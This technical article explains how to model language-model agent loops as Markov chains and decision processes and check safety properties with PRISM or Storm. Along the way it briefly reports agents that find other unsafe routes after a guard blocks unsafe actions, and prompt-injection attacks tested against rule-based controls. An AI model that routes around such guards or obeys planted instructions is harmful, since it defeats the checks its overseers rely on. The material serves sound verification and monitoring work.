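# Probabilistic and Statistical Model Checking of Language-Model Agent Scaffolds

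## Agent loops, Markov models and the questions a model checker answers

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to reach a given situation. It starts from a mathematical model that lists the system's states and the probability of each step between them. Engineers use it for systems that involve chance, such as noisy sensors, ageing hardware and network protocols that make random choices, and more recently for language-model agents. An agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop and acts on the replies. Because the replies vary, the outcome does too. If engineers can estimate how often each kind of reply occurs, they can represent the loop as a Markov model, and a program called a model checker can compute how often the agent will finish its task, overrun its budget or do damage. Statistical model checking estimates the same quantities from a sample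 of real or simulated runs instead of from equations.

### One turn of the loop

The scaffold is the ordinary program around the language model. It builds prompts, runs tools, applies checks and decides when to stop. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the term for any part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering*, treat the two words as near-synonyms. A scaffold can be as small as Mini-SWE-Agent's, the smallest of the eleven, which is about 100 lines of Python: a loop, a prompt template, one tool (the command line), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps.

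An agent that clears old log files off a server, for example, works in a loop. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and the messages so far, and sends it to the language model in one model call. It extracts the proposed command from the reply, checks it against any rules the developer wrote, runs it, and adds the output to the list of messages. Then it checks whether to stop and, if not, repeats the cycle. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this cycle of prompt, model call, action and observation as the most basic machinery an agent can have. A trace is the recorded sequence of steps from one run.

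O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, writes the turn as two functions. A prompt function p turns the current state s into a prompt p(s). A harness function h takes the state and the model's reply r and returns the next state h(s, r), which may be a halting state. Both functions are plain code. O'Connor allows the model in between to be random, and from there it is a short step to a transition probability. Add up the probabilities of all the replies that lead from s to some next state s′:

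P(s, s′) = sum of Pr(r | p(s)) over all replies r with h(s, r) = s′

Millions of differently worded replies can lead to the same next state, so a model of the loop can be far smaller than a model of the language model. It only has to predict how often the reply falls into each of a few classes, not the exact wording. Tools may also need probabilities, for example if a search service sometimes times out.

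The randomness comes from how tokens (words or pieces of words) are chosen. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that serves it usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so two runs from the same prompt should be identical.

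In practice, repeated runs differ even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. At temperature zero, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs. Floating-point rounding, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests are enough to change which token the model produces. Runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the differences then grow because each turn's output goes into the next turn's prompt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds other causes, including ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, timeouts and retry rules.

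### Chains, choices and policies

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, independent of earlier history. The log-clearing agent, for example, moves from "working" to "done" with probability 0.7, regardless of how it reached "working". The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Some states lead only back to themselves, so a run that enters one stays there. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agents as Markov chains with several intermediate states for reasoning and tool use and two final states for success and failure.

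Modelling an agent's steps as a Markov chain takes extra effort, but it helps developers predict the effect of changes to the agent. Suppose a company measures that its refund agent completes 72% of benchmark tasks, and wants to know how a larger step budget or a fallback for an unreliable tool would change that rate. The company can't work this out from the 72% alone, but it can estimate it from the chain, provided that the chain describes the agent well.

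A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which some states also offer a nondeterministic choice, meaning one with no assigned probabilities. For example, after a failed command the agent might retry or hand the task to a person, and the developer may not know how often each will happen. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) explains the difference between chance and choice with Orchard, a children's board game in which players gather fruit before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but when it lands on the basket, the player may take any fruit, and the rules assign no probabilities to that choice. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li et al., 2025) points to tools whose behaviour nobody has modelled as a source of nondeterminism in agents. The result is a Markov chain if every outcome in the agent's surroundings has a probability,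 and an MDP otherwise.

A policy is a rule that settles every nondeterministic choice in an MDP, such as "always retry" or "hand over after the first failure". Once the policy is fixed, the only remaining choices are random, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

People most often want to know a reachability probability, which is the probability of entering a given set of states, either eventually or within a certain number of steps. Koohestani and colleagues give the example of bounding the probability that a flight-booking agent calls the booking tool before the user has confirmed. In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, so the checker computes the lowest and highest values that any policy can produce.

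Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for writing such requirements. The formula P≤0.01 [ F harm ] means that the agent eventually (F) reaches a state labeled "harm" with probability at most 0.01. Replacing F with F≤10 limits the requirement to the first ten steps. For an MDP, the formula is true only if it holds under every policy. The model checkers PRISM and Storm accept PCTL formulas and can return the probability itself instead of true or false.

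### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Here is the log-clearing agent as a model. The numbers are invented, and the same four will serve throughout.

| The model proposes | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| a correct command | a = 0.70 | the task is done |
| a harmless wrong command | b = 0.28 | retry |
| a destructive command | c = 0.02 | a guard blocks it with probability g = 0.90, which leads to a retry; otherwise harm occurs |

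The guard is a part of the scaffold that inspects commands before they run. A destructive command might, for example, delete the live database along with the logs. The model's three states are "working", "done" and "harm". From "working", the agent reaches "done" with probability 0.70 and "harm" with probability c(1−g) = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. It stays in "working" with probability b + cg = 0.28 + 0.018 = 0.298.

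Let the scaffold retry as often as it likes, and call the probability of eventual harm H. Harm can come in the present round, or the round can end in a retry, after which the agent is exactly where it started and faces H again:

H = c(1−g) + (b + cg) H

Move the H terms to one side and use the fact that a + b + c = 1:

H = c(1−g) / (a + c(1−g)) = 0.002 / 0.702 ≈ 0.0028

So about 0.28% of tasks, or one in 351, end in harm. The rest end well, because a loop that finishes with probability 0.702 in every round eventually terminates with probability 1. A real scaffold has more states and therefore more equations of the same kind.

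Removing the guard (g = 0) raises the probability of harm to 0.02/0.72, or 2.8%, so the guard reduces it roughly tenfold. With the guard in place, switching to a weaker model that gets the command right only 35% of the time, but proposes destructive commands no more often, doubles the probability of harm to 0.57%. Each round is no more dangerous than before, but there are more rounds, and each one is another chance to go wrong. Doubling c while holding a fixed has exactly the same effect.

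With the choice from earlier added, the agent may either retry or hand over to a person after a failed round. Under the policy "always hand over", the agent runs only one round, harm has probability 0.2%, and the agent finishes 70% of its tasks. Under "always retry", harm has probability 0.28% and the agent finishes 99.7%. Every mixture of the two policies gives values in between. The requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ] therefore holds in this MDP whatever the agent does after a failure, so checking it doesn't require knowing how often the agent retries.

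### When the model may return anything

An older and stricter kind of checking does not use a, b or c. It assumes that the language model can return any reply and checks whether some sequence of replies leads to harm. In the example, a destructive command can get past the guard, so the result is "harm is possible", and it would be the same if c were one in a billion. Modelling the example as an MDP, with the type of command as a nondeterministic choice, is no more informative, because the probability of harm ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the policy. It is 0 if the policy always proposes the correct command, and 1 if it always proposes the destructive command, which eventually gets past the guard.

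Several tools for agents take this worst-case approach. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts an agent's workflow graph from the code and checks, for example, whether the graph can reach a destructive tool. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks how several agents coordinate their work. It represents each language-model decision as an either/or branch, and the checker follows both branches even where a real model would take one of them nearly every time.

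An answer of "harm is impossible" doesn't depend on logs or estimates, and neither a new model nor an attacker can overturn it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, get such a guarantee by treating the language model as an arbitrary function whose output must pass a type check before it runs. To test it, they forced agents to obey instructions that an attacker had planted in the data. For each of four models, all 735 attacks failed with the rules on, compared with between 425 and 621 with the rules off. The rules also blocked some legitimate actions, so the agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks with them and 523 without.

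A guarantee that holds "whatever the model does" is also limited to what the scaffold enforces. All 48 of Xia and colleagues' coordination protocols passed the checker, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs still ended in deadlock, with agents waiting on one another forever. The agents had taken permitted steps in the wrong order, and the monitor did not enforce the order.

Worst-case analysis of an agent with a command line will often show only that harm is possible, which doesn't help a developer decide whether a better guard is worth the money. The probabilistic model can help, because it shows that raising g from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the probability of harm per task from 0.28% to 0.03%. But these figures depend on four estimates and don't account for an attacker who chooses the replies. A risk of 0.28% is also not necessarily small, because if tasks are independent, an agent that performs 250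 of them is more likely than not to cause harm at least once. It is sensible to build the scaffold without anything it doesn't need, and to estimate the probabilities of the dangers that remain.

### How the number can be wrong

The 0.28% depends on the states, on the probabilities and on the computation, and any of them can be at fault.

The states come first because they determine what the model can express. The example has a single "working" state, so the ninth retry is identical to the first, although by then the real prompt contains nine failed attempts. The example also gives every task the same chance of success, which can lead to large errors. In runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that same chance on each attempt, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times.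 The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were nearly hopeless.

The same worry applies when the guard blocks an action. In the example, a block sends the agent back to a clean start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent verification, describes a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. So c may no longer be 0.02 after a block.

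Even with the right states, a developer still has to estimate the probabilities, usually from logs, and this is hard for rare events. If the true value of c is 0.02, a log of 100 independent model calls will contain no destructive command about 13% of the time, and a developer who estimates c by counting will then conclude that harm is impossible. The analysis must therefore carry the error bars on the estimates through to the result.

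The computation is easy here because it is a single division, but larger models are harder. Even the full Orchard game, which is simple enough for small children, has about 22,500 states, and a checker typically solves equations on that scale only to a stated precision. Simulation avoids the equations but adds sampling error, which is most troublesome for rare events, such as one that happens once in 351 runs.

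## Building a finite model of a scaffold

The developer has to decide what counts as a state, because a real scaffold doesn't come with a list of states. They also have to decide which replies count as the same outcome and what information the finite model can omit. These decisions define the state abstraction, which maps an agent's full situation (its context, files and memory) to one of finitely many model states.

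### From the code to a PRISM program

The first step is to find the control states, which are the points in the code where the scaffold waits for something uncertain, such as a model reply, a tool result or a user's answer. The code between two such points is deterministic, so it needs no states of its own. The log-clearing agent has one such point, the model call, and the other states in its model are the ways a run can end.

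Next, the developer sorts the possible replies into outcomes. Two replies can share an outcome if the scaffold does the same thing after both and the difference between them doesn't matter to the question. A scaffold without a guard would run both harmless wrong commands and destructive ones, but the example separates them because the difference matters to the question. Replies with no command usually need their own outcome, although here they can count as harmless failures.

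Each limit in the scaffold's code becomes a counter in the model's state. A scaffold that stops after three rounds behaves differently in the third, so the state must include the round number. A token budget also needs a counter, but token counts run into the hundreds of thousands, so it helps to count in coarse units. With three rounds and a budget of 20 units, one "working" state becomes as many as 60.

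Finally, the developer labels the bad states and the goal states. Both labels are needed because an agent can avoid every bad state without ever reaching a goal. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had five small open models steer across a slippery 4×4 grid with holes in the ice, and used Storm to compute the probability of falling in. It was between 0.96 and 0.98 for four of the models and 0 for Mistral 7B. But Mistral could only ever visit four squares, so it never reached the goal, which is six moves from the start.

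Here is the log-clearing agent with a limit of three rounds, written in the language of PRISM:

```
dtmc

const double a = 0.70;  // correct command
const double b = 0.28;  // harmless wrong command
const double c = 0.02;  // destructive command
const double g = 0.90;  // guard blocks a destructive command
const int N = 3;        // rounds allowed

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 done, 2 harm, 3 stopped
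  r : [1..N] init 1;    // current round

  [] s=0 & r<N -> a:(s'=1) + c*(1-g):(s'=2) + (b+c*g):(r'=r+1);
  [] s=0 & r=N -> a:(s'=1) + c*(1-g):(s'=2) + (b+c*g):(s'=3);
  [] s=1 | s=2 | s=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "done" = s=1;
label "harm" = s=2;
label "stopped" = s=3;
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Each line that begins with `[]` is a command. The part to the left of the arrow is a guard, a condition on the current state (different from the guard that inspects the agent's commands). The part to the right lists the possible updates with their probabilities, and a prime marks a variable's new value. The first command covers rounds one and two, where a failure leads to another round, and the second covers round three, where a failure ends the run. The last command keeps a finished run in the same state.

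This model is still small enough to solve by hand. The probability of harm is 0.002 × (1 + 0.298 + 0.298²), or 0.277%, compared with 0.285% without a limit. The limit also leaves 2.6% of tasks unfinished. For this agent, a retry limit reduces the probability of harm very little because most runs end before reaching it.

The program has ten reachable states, more than it needs. The variable `r` keeps its value after the run ends, so PRISM distinguishes "done in round one" from "done in round two". Resetting `r` to 1 whenever a run ends would reduce the number to six without changing any of the probabilities. In a model with a dozen variables, resetting those that are no longer needed can determine whether the model fits in memory.

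To let the agent hand over to a person after a failed round, the developer changes `dtmc` to `mdp`, adds a value `s=4` for "the round failed", sends failed rounds there, and writes two commands:

```
[retry]    s=4 & r<N -> (s'=0) & (r'=r+1);
[handover] s=4       -> (s'=3);
```

In rounds one and two both guards are true, so an MDP has a nondeterministic choice between the two commands. If the first line still declares the model a `dtmc`, PRISM shows a warning and then picks each command with probability one half, a value nobody has measured for the agent. Storm also accepts the PRISM language, and Volk and colleagues show how to build MDPs for Storm directly in Python.

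### When a finite model exists

PRISM needs a finite range for every variable, except in some analyses that rely on simulation. A language model always meets this requirement in one sense. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is a Markov chain whose states are the roughly T^K texts that fit in the window. For GPT-3, the table of transition probabilities would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, so this chain is useful for proofs but too large to compute with. It also leaves out the agent's files and databases, which can grow far beyond the window.

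Koohestani and colleagues therefore classify agents by the memory the scaffold carries from one step to the next. They define a trace as a sequence of perception-action pairs and ask what kind of set the possible traces form.

| Memory carried between steps | Possible traces | Model to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Regular language | Finite Markov chain or MDP | A booking agent that fills in a destination, date and budget |
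| A stack | Context-free language | Probabilistic pushdown model | An agent that pauses one task for a subtask, then resumes it |
| Unbounded, with free reading and writing | Recursively enumerable language | None that works in general | A research agent that keeps adding notes and rereading them |

A language here is a set of sequences, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise its members. For agents of this kind, reachability is decidable, meaning that an algorithm always finds the answer, and PRISM and Storm work without modification.

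A context-free language allows nesting to any depth, like brackets inside brackets. The scaffold keeps a stack of unfinished tasks and can read only the top one. Suppose an agent finishes a task directly with probability 0.4 and otherwise splits it into two subtasks, each of which may split again. The probability x that all the work eventually ends is the smaller solution of x = 0.4 + 0.6x², which is 2/3. With probability 1/3, the agent keeps creating subtasks forever. The equation is quadratic because both subtasks must end, whereas a finite Markov chain produces only linear equations. Koohestani and colleagues note that one can pose reachability questions on such models, but they offer no procedure for answering them. To use PRISM, a developer would normally cap the depth of the stack, which makes the model finite.

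A set of traces is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members one by one. An agent with unlimited notes can imitate any computer program, so deciding whether it will ever reach a harmful state is as hard as the halting problem. No algorithm can decide this for every such agent.

This undecidability result rarely matters in practice, because most scaffolds have step limits, token budgets or storage quotas, any of which can make the problem finite. A scaffold's class depends more on these settings than on its framework. An agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls is in the regular class if it only rereads a fixed window of its history, and in the unbounded class if it can save and reread without limit. A system of several agents with bounded memory is also finite, but the agents' state counts multiply, so five agents with ten states each have 100,000 joint states. If the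 agents share an unbounded store, the problem becomes undecidable again.

Size is the harder problem. An agent with 50 steps and a disk can get into finitely many situations, but far too many to list, so the developer has to merge some of them into shared states. Koohestani and colleagues require the merging to be "exact for control", which means that two situations may share a state only if the same moves are possible from both. This preserves the set of possible traces but not necessarily their probabilities, because the language model might make a destructive move ten times as often in one situation as in another that allows the same moves.

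### Two situations in one state

For example, a booking agent might ask the user to confirm a flight. Half of all users say yes and half say no. Either way, the agent then checks the calendar. It books the flight if the user said yes and stops if the user said no, so it never books without permission.

Now suppose the model has a single state for "checking the calendar". Half of the runs that pass through it go on to a booking, so the transition from "calendar" to "booked" gets probability 0.5. The chain then contains the path from "user said no" to "calendar" to "booked", with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. According to the model, a quarter of all runs end in a booking that the user refused, but the true figure is zero.

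The state breaks the Markov property because the probability of a booking depends on how the agent got there. It is 1 after the user says yes and 0 after the user says no. More data won't correct the chain's estimate of 0.5, because that is the true average of the two cases. An agent that always did the opposite of what the user said would produce the same chain, with the same estimate that 25% of runs end in a forbidden booking, although its true rate is 50%.

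The remedy is to split the state in two by adding a variable that records the user's answer. For any safety property, the state should contain at least the facts the property mentions. These facts may not be enough, because other parts of the history can also affect what the language model does.

### Where the states come from

The most direct way to choose states is to write them by hand, as conditions such as "the tests have passed" or "more than five rounds have gone by". AgentGuard, a monitor that learns a model while the agent runs, uses hand-written rules like these. A developer who knows the safety requirement can include a condition for the user's answer. But the rules take work to write and can break when someone renames a tool or changes what the agent remembers.

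The scaffold's own code can supply part of the list. *Agentproof* extracts workflow graphs from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. LangGraph programs name their nodes and edges explicitly, while in CrewAI the graph follows from a list of tasks and a setting for how to run them. The tool converts all of them into one kind of graph, whose nodes include model calls, tools, routers and human approval. In 27 test cases it found every node and edge, though it recognised LangGraph's human-approval nodes only if their names contained the word "human".

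Such a graph is a good list of control states, but it has no probabilities and treats every conditional branch as possible. Writing a probability on each edge would repeat the booking mistake, because the graph has one calendar node however the agent reached it. *Agentproof* helps by compiling each rule, such as "no booking before confirmation", into a small automaton that records whether the confirmation has happened. It then explores pairs of graph node and automaton state, so the calendar node appears twice, once with confirmation and once without. A developer can avoid the mistake by estimating probabilities separately for each pair, but not by estimating them on the plain graph and forming the pairs afterwards. The graph offers little for an agent like Mini-SWE-Agent, whose code is a single loop, because nearly all the variety is in the model's replies.

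When the code gives so little information, developers can turn to recorded runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines the state simply as the agent's last action. On twelve public datasets, this gave automata with 7 to 43 states that could follow nearly every step of runs not used to build them. A single automaton built from the runs of four language models on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench could replay each model's runs in full, which suggests that the scaffold and the tasks shape the possible paths more than the language model does.

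But following a run only requires that each step be possible, and merging states makes more steps possible. The rule puts every calendar check in one state, so it has the flaw described above. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their automata accept sequences that no run contained. They also delete most transitions that occur only once in the data. This is reasonable for predicting an agent's usual next step, but those rare transitions may matter most in a safety model.

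#### Decision trees: TriCEGAR

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, let the data choose the conditions. Their system takes a snapshot of selected variables at each tool call and builds a decision tree of yes/no tests, such as "has the agent written any files?" Each leaf of the tree is a state. To pick a test, the system looks at how well it predicts the agent's next tool call, using a quantity called information gain:

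IG(B, π) = H(A | B) − (|B_true| / |B|) · H(A | B_true) − (|B_false| / |B|) · H(A | B_false)

B is a group of snapshots, and π is the test that divides it into B_true and B_false. A is the next tool call. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible next calls, which measures unpredictability in bits. In the booking example, the calendar snapshots are split evenly between "book" and "stop", so their entropy is 1 bit. The test "did the user say yes?" produces two groups in which the next call is perfectly predictable, so its gain is 1 bit, the maximum, and the tree splits the state correctly. The tree can make this split only if the developer chose to record the user's answer, because developers still select the variables manually.

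The next tool call is also an incomplete guide. If a coding agent always runs the tests after an edit, the next call is the same whether or not the edit broke the program. A split that separates these two situations therefore has no information gain, and the tree leaves them together, even though the tests are bound to fail in one and likely to pass in the other. *TriCEGAR* describes its abstraction as "model-irrelevance", a term from a 2006 classification by Li and co-authors. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an abstraction preserves rewards and transition probabilities. A weaker type preserves only the action that a policy selects. TriCEGAR's splitting rule aims at something like the weaker type, but PCTL formulas need the transition probabilities.

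The second half of the design is meant to repair bad merges by adapting counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard method in verification. When the model violates a requirement, the checker produces a path that shows the violation, and the system looks for that path in the recorded runs. If no run contains it, the system splits the state responsible and checks again. With the merged calendar state, the checker would find the path from "no" to "calendar" to "booked", no recorded run would contain it, and the system would split the state. The probabilistic version of this loop did not exist when the paper appeared. The prototype builds the first tree, makes an MDP from it and passes that to Storm, but the refinement was "ongoing work".

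The only trial in the paper shows why refinement matters. For an agent that reads and writes files, the researchers generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 test traces with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or lopsided ratios of reads to writes. The system flags runs that are improbable under the learned model. It caught the length and ratio anomalies but raised many false alarms about ratios, which the researchers attribute to overly broad states.

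A path that is missing from the log may be impossible, or it may just be rare, like the destructive commands that a short log can miss. If refinement treated unrecorded paths as errors of abstraction, it could remove from the model the dangerous behavior that the check is meant to find.

#### Automata learning: ATLAS

Defining states by what happens afterwards, instead of by recorded variables, would solve the booking problem. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that tries to break into test computers. A language model first sorts the raw commands and outputs into categories, such as "found an exploitable setting", and then merges categories that mean the same thing. The Alergia algorithm arranges the runs in a tree, with one branch for each distinct history, and merges two points if the runs continue from them in statistically similar ways. Given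 enough runs, Alergia would keep the two calendar checks separate without a variable for the user's answer, because one leads to a booking and the other doesn't.

This approach requires a lot of data. The researchers recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run. One of the resulting chains has 57 states, which leaves an average of at most about seven recorded steps per state. That is enough to reveal an agent's usual strategy. When the researchers used the chains to guide a small language model one step at a time, it broke into the machines in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without help. But seven steps per state are far too few to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one, and two situations that differ only in a rare danger will probably be merged. *ATLAS* leaves probabilistic model checking to future work, and Dantas and colleagues found no study in their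 survey that does PRISM-style checking of PCTL formulas against agents' plans.

#### Changing the scaffold to fit the model

All these methods rely on a guess about which parts of the history affect the language model's output. A developer can also restrict what the model sees. In the ice experiment, Gross and colleagues put only the current state in the prompt, so the reply could not depend on anything earlier. They fixed the random seeds, asked the model for a move in each reachable square, and got an exact Markov chain. This worked because the game already had a complete mathematical description, which servers and websites lack.

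The results of Chittepu and colleagues suggest that agents on more complex tasks could also work with less history. They searched for short programs that update a compact summary after each step, and gave the agent the summary instead of its full history. In two text-based simulated environments, the agents' input shrank by up to 71% and 57%, with no detectable change in the success rate. Such a summary isn't enough to make a small finite model, since it can contain text and the environment may have its own memory. Because the search selects for success and brevity, a summary could also omit a fact that matters only for safety.

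### Who settles each choice

After fixing the states, the developer has to decide which branches get probabilities. A branch can have them if its outcomes occur with stable, measurable frequencies. If a person may choose the outcome deliberately, or if the frequencies are unknown or likely to shift, it is safer to model the branch as a nondeterministic choice.

| Choice | Settled by | Usual treatment |
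|---|---|---|
| Which kind of command comes next | The language model | Probability |
| Whether a tool times out | Tool and network | Probability if the failure rate is stable |
| Whether the user confirms | The user | Nondeterministic, unless there are data on similar users |
| What a web page says | Its author, perhaps an attacker | Nondeterministic |
| Which of several agents acts next | The scheduler | Nondeterministic, or a probability if it picks at random |

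The rows interact. If an attacker can plant instructions on a web page, the probability of a destructive command depends on whether the page contains them. The model should therefore begin with a nondeterministic choice between a clean page and a poisoned one, with separate reply probabilities for each.

Nondeterminism can also make a crude abstraction safe. In the booking example, suppose the developer keeps the single calendar state but replaces the 0.5 with a nondeterministic choice between booking and stopping. The probability of a forbidden booking then ranges from 0 to 0.5. This wide range contains the true value for both the obedient and disobedient agents, whereas the 25% was wrong for both.

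When a model includes nondeterministic choices, the probability of an outcome can vary with the policy that makes them, so the developer also has to report the right end of the range. In TriCEGAR's model, the agent's choice of tool is nondeterministic and each tool's results have probabilities. The prototype computes Pmax(success), the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve, and Pmin(failure), the lowest probability of failure. *TriCEGAR* calls these "conservative risk indicators" and suggests a warning when Pmin(failure) passes a threshold.

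Pmin(failure) and Pmax(success) are the most optimistic values available. Suppose the log-clearing agent has two tools. One archives old logs and loses data in 1% of tasks, and the other deletes files directly and loses data in 20%. Pmin(failure) is 1%, the failure rate if the agent always archives. If the agent instead deletes nine times out of ten, it loses data in 18.1% of tasks, but a warning set to go off when Pmin(failure) exceeds 5% never does. When every run ends in either success or failure, Pmax(success) is 1 − Pmin(failure), or 99% here, so it adds no information.

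A safety claim needs Pmin(success) and Pmax(failure) instead, which are 80% and 20% in this example. Koohestani and colleagues' earlier paper on automata does take the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state over all policies. If the model treats transitions that never occurred in the log as impossible, as in TriCEGAR, even Pmax(failure) covers only logged transitions.

The agent's tool choice can also be modeled as probabilistic, because the language model makes the choice and the log records how often it picks each tool in each state. Using those frequencies as probabilities turns the MDP into a Markov chain and gives 18.1%, the figure for this agent. That figure holds only while the agent keeps choosing tools at the same rates, whereas 20% is an upper bound for any mixture of the two tools.

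## Estimating the probabilities from recorded runs

After choosing the states and deciding which branches get probabilities, a developer estimates those probabilities from recorded runs. Simple counting is enough for common events. Probabilities are harder to estimate for events that are rare or absent in the log, and even small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the model-checking result.

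### Counting one row

Each time the agent visits a state, the log records where it went next. The frequency estimate of the transition from state i to state j is the share of visits that continued to j:

P(i, j) ≈ n_ij / n_i

Here n_i is the number of recorded visits to state i, and n_ij is the number of those visits that led to state j. The estimates for all transitions out of one state form a row of the model's probability table. In an MDP, the developer counts transitions separately for each choice, so the estimates for a choice that the agent seldom makes are based on little data.

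Suppose the log-clearing agent's 100 recorded model calls produced 71 correct commands, 29 harmless wrong ones and no destructive ones. The frequency estimate of c is then 0. Laplace smoothing avoids such zeros by adding a constant α, usually 1, to every count. With k possible outcomes, the estimate becomes (n_ij + α) / (n_i + kα).

| Proposed command | Count | Frequency | Smoothed, α = 1 | 95% interval |
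|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71 | 0.71 | 72/103 = 0.699 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
| Harmless but wrong | 29 | 0.29 | 30/103 = 0.291 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Destructive | 0 | 0 | 1/103 = 0.0097 | 0.0002 to 0.036 |

The intervals in the last column come from a Bayesian version of the same calculation. It starts with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over rows of probabilities that add up to 1, and treats every possible row as equally likely. Updating this distribution on the counts gives another Dirichlet distribution, called the posterior, whose mean is the smoothed estimate. Under the posterior, each entry in the row follows a Beta distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For the destructive command, the distribution is Beta(1, 102), and the interval includes the true value of c, 0.02, even though the log contains no destructive command. With the smoothed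 estimates and g = 0.90, the estimated probability of harm is 0.14%, about half the true 0.28%.

For an event that never occurred, the smoothed estimate depends only on the size of the log and the number of outcomes. With three outcomes, it is 1/13 (7.7%) after ten calls and 1/10,003 (0.01%) after 10,000. If the developer splits destructive commands into three kinds, and none appears in the log, their combined estimate after 100 calls rises from 1/103 (1.0%) to 3/105 (2.9%), although the agent has not changed. The interval is therefore more informative than the smoothed estimate for a rare, dangerous event.

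### Transitions missing from the log

Treating an unrecorded transition as impossible can turn a probability of 1 into an estimate of 0. Suppose an agent keeps checking whether a backup has finished, and each check succeeds with probability 0.001. The agent will eventually succeed with probability 1. But a log of 500 checks has a 61% chance of containing no success, and a Markov chain fitted to the transition frequencies in such a log would give eventual success a probability of 0. Bazille, Genest and colleagues, in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (2020), warn of this error.

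Collecting more data doesn't fully solve the problem, because after any number of failed checks, the probability of success might be zero or just very small. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this rules out a general guarantee about what eventually happens, unless the developer knows which transitions are possible or knows a lower bound on their probabilities.

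A scaffold's developer often knows which transitions are possible, because the code rules some out, such as a move from "the guard blocked the command" straight to "harm". For model calls, it is safer to treat every class of reply as possible, since a language model gives almost any text some probability.

Smoothing should apply only to possible transitions, because otherwise the checker can report dangers that don't exist. Suppose the booking agent's scaffold makes it impossible to book a flight after the user has refused. If the developer smooths every pair of states, this transition gets a positive probability, and the checker reports forbidden bookings that can't happen. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a safety monitor for agents that avoids this by smoothing only the transitions that a hand-written rule allows.

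### The tasks behind the log

An estimate from a log describes the agent on the tasks in that log. Suppose the log-clearing agent proposes a destructive command in 0.5% of calls on tidy servers and 8% of calls on cluttered ones. If 80% of the recorded calls come from tidy servers, c is 0.02. If the company moves the agent to a fleet where half of the calls are on cluttered servers, c rises to 0.0425, although neither the language model nor the scaffold has changed. More runs on the old fleet would make the estimate of 0.02 more precise but would not correct it for the new fleet.

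Benchmarks have the same limitation, since their designers choose the mix of tasks. Wang and Wei draw inputs uniformly by default and suggest using the real distribution when it is known. Even with the right mix, counting calls gives extra weight to long runs. If easy tasks take one call and hard tasks take nine, a log with equal numbers of each gets 90% of its calls from hard tasks.

The guard's success rate g also depends on which destructive commands it checks. A log of 1,000 model calls contains about 20 destructive commands, too few to tell whether g is 0.90 or 0.80. The developer can instead test the guard on a few hundred destructive commands from a prepared collection. But if the collection consists of blatant cases, such as erasing a whole disk, and the agent's real mistakes are subtler, the estimate of g will be too high.

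### TraceToChain: fitting a chain and testing the fit

TraceToChain, the pipeline described in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, automatically builds a Markov chain from traces and tests whether the chain fits. It first converts each step of a run into a list of numbers. The numbers can encode simple facts, such as the tool type, whether the step is a retry and any error code, or they can come from a text encoder applied to the agent's reasoning.

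The pipeline then groups similar steps using Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least internal variation. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own group than to the nearest other one. Each group becomes a state, in addition to the success and failure states. This method groups steps by their features, not by what follows them, so the booking agent's two calendar checks would share a state unless the features included the user's answer.

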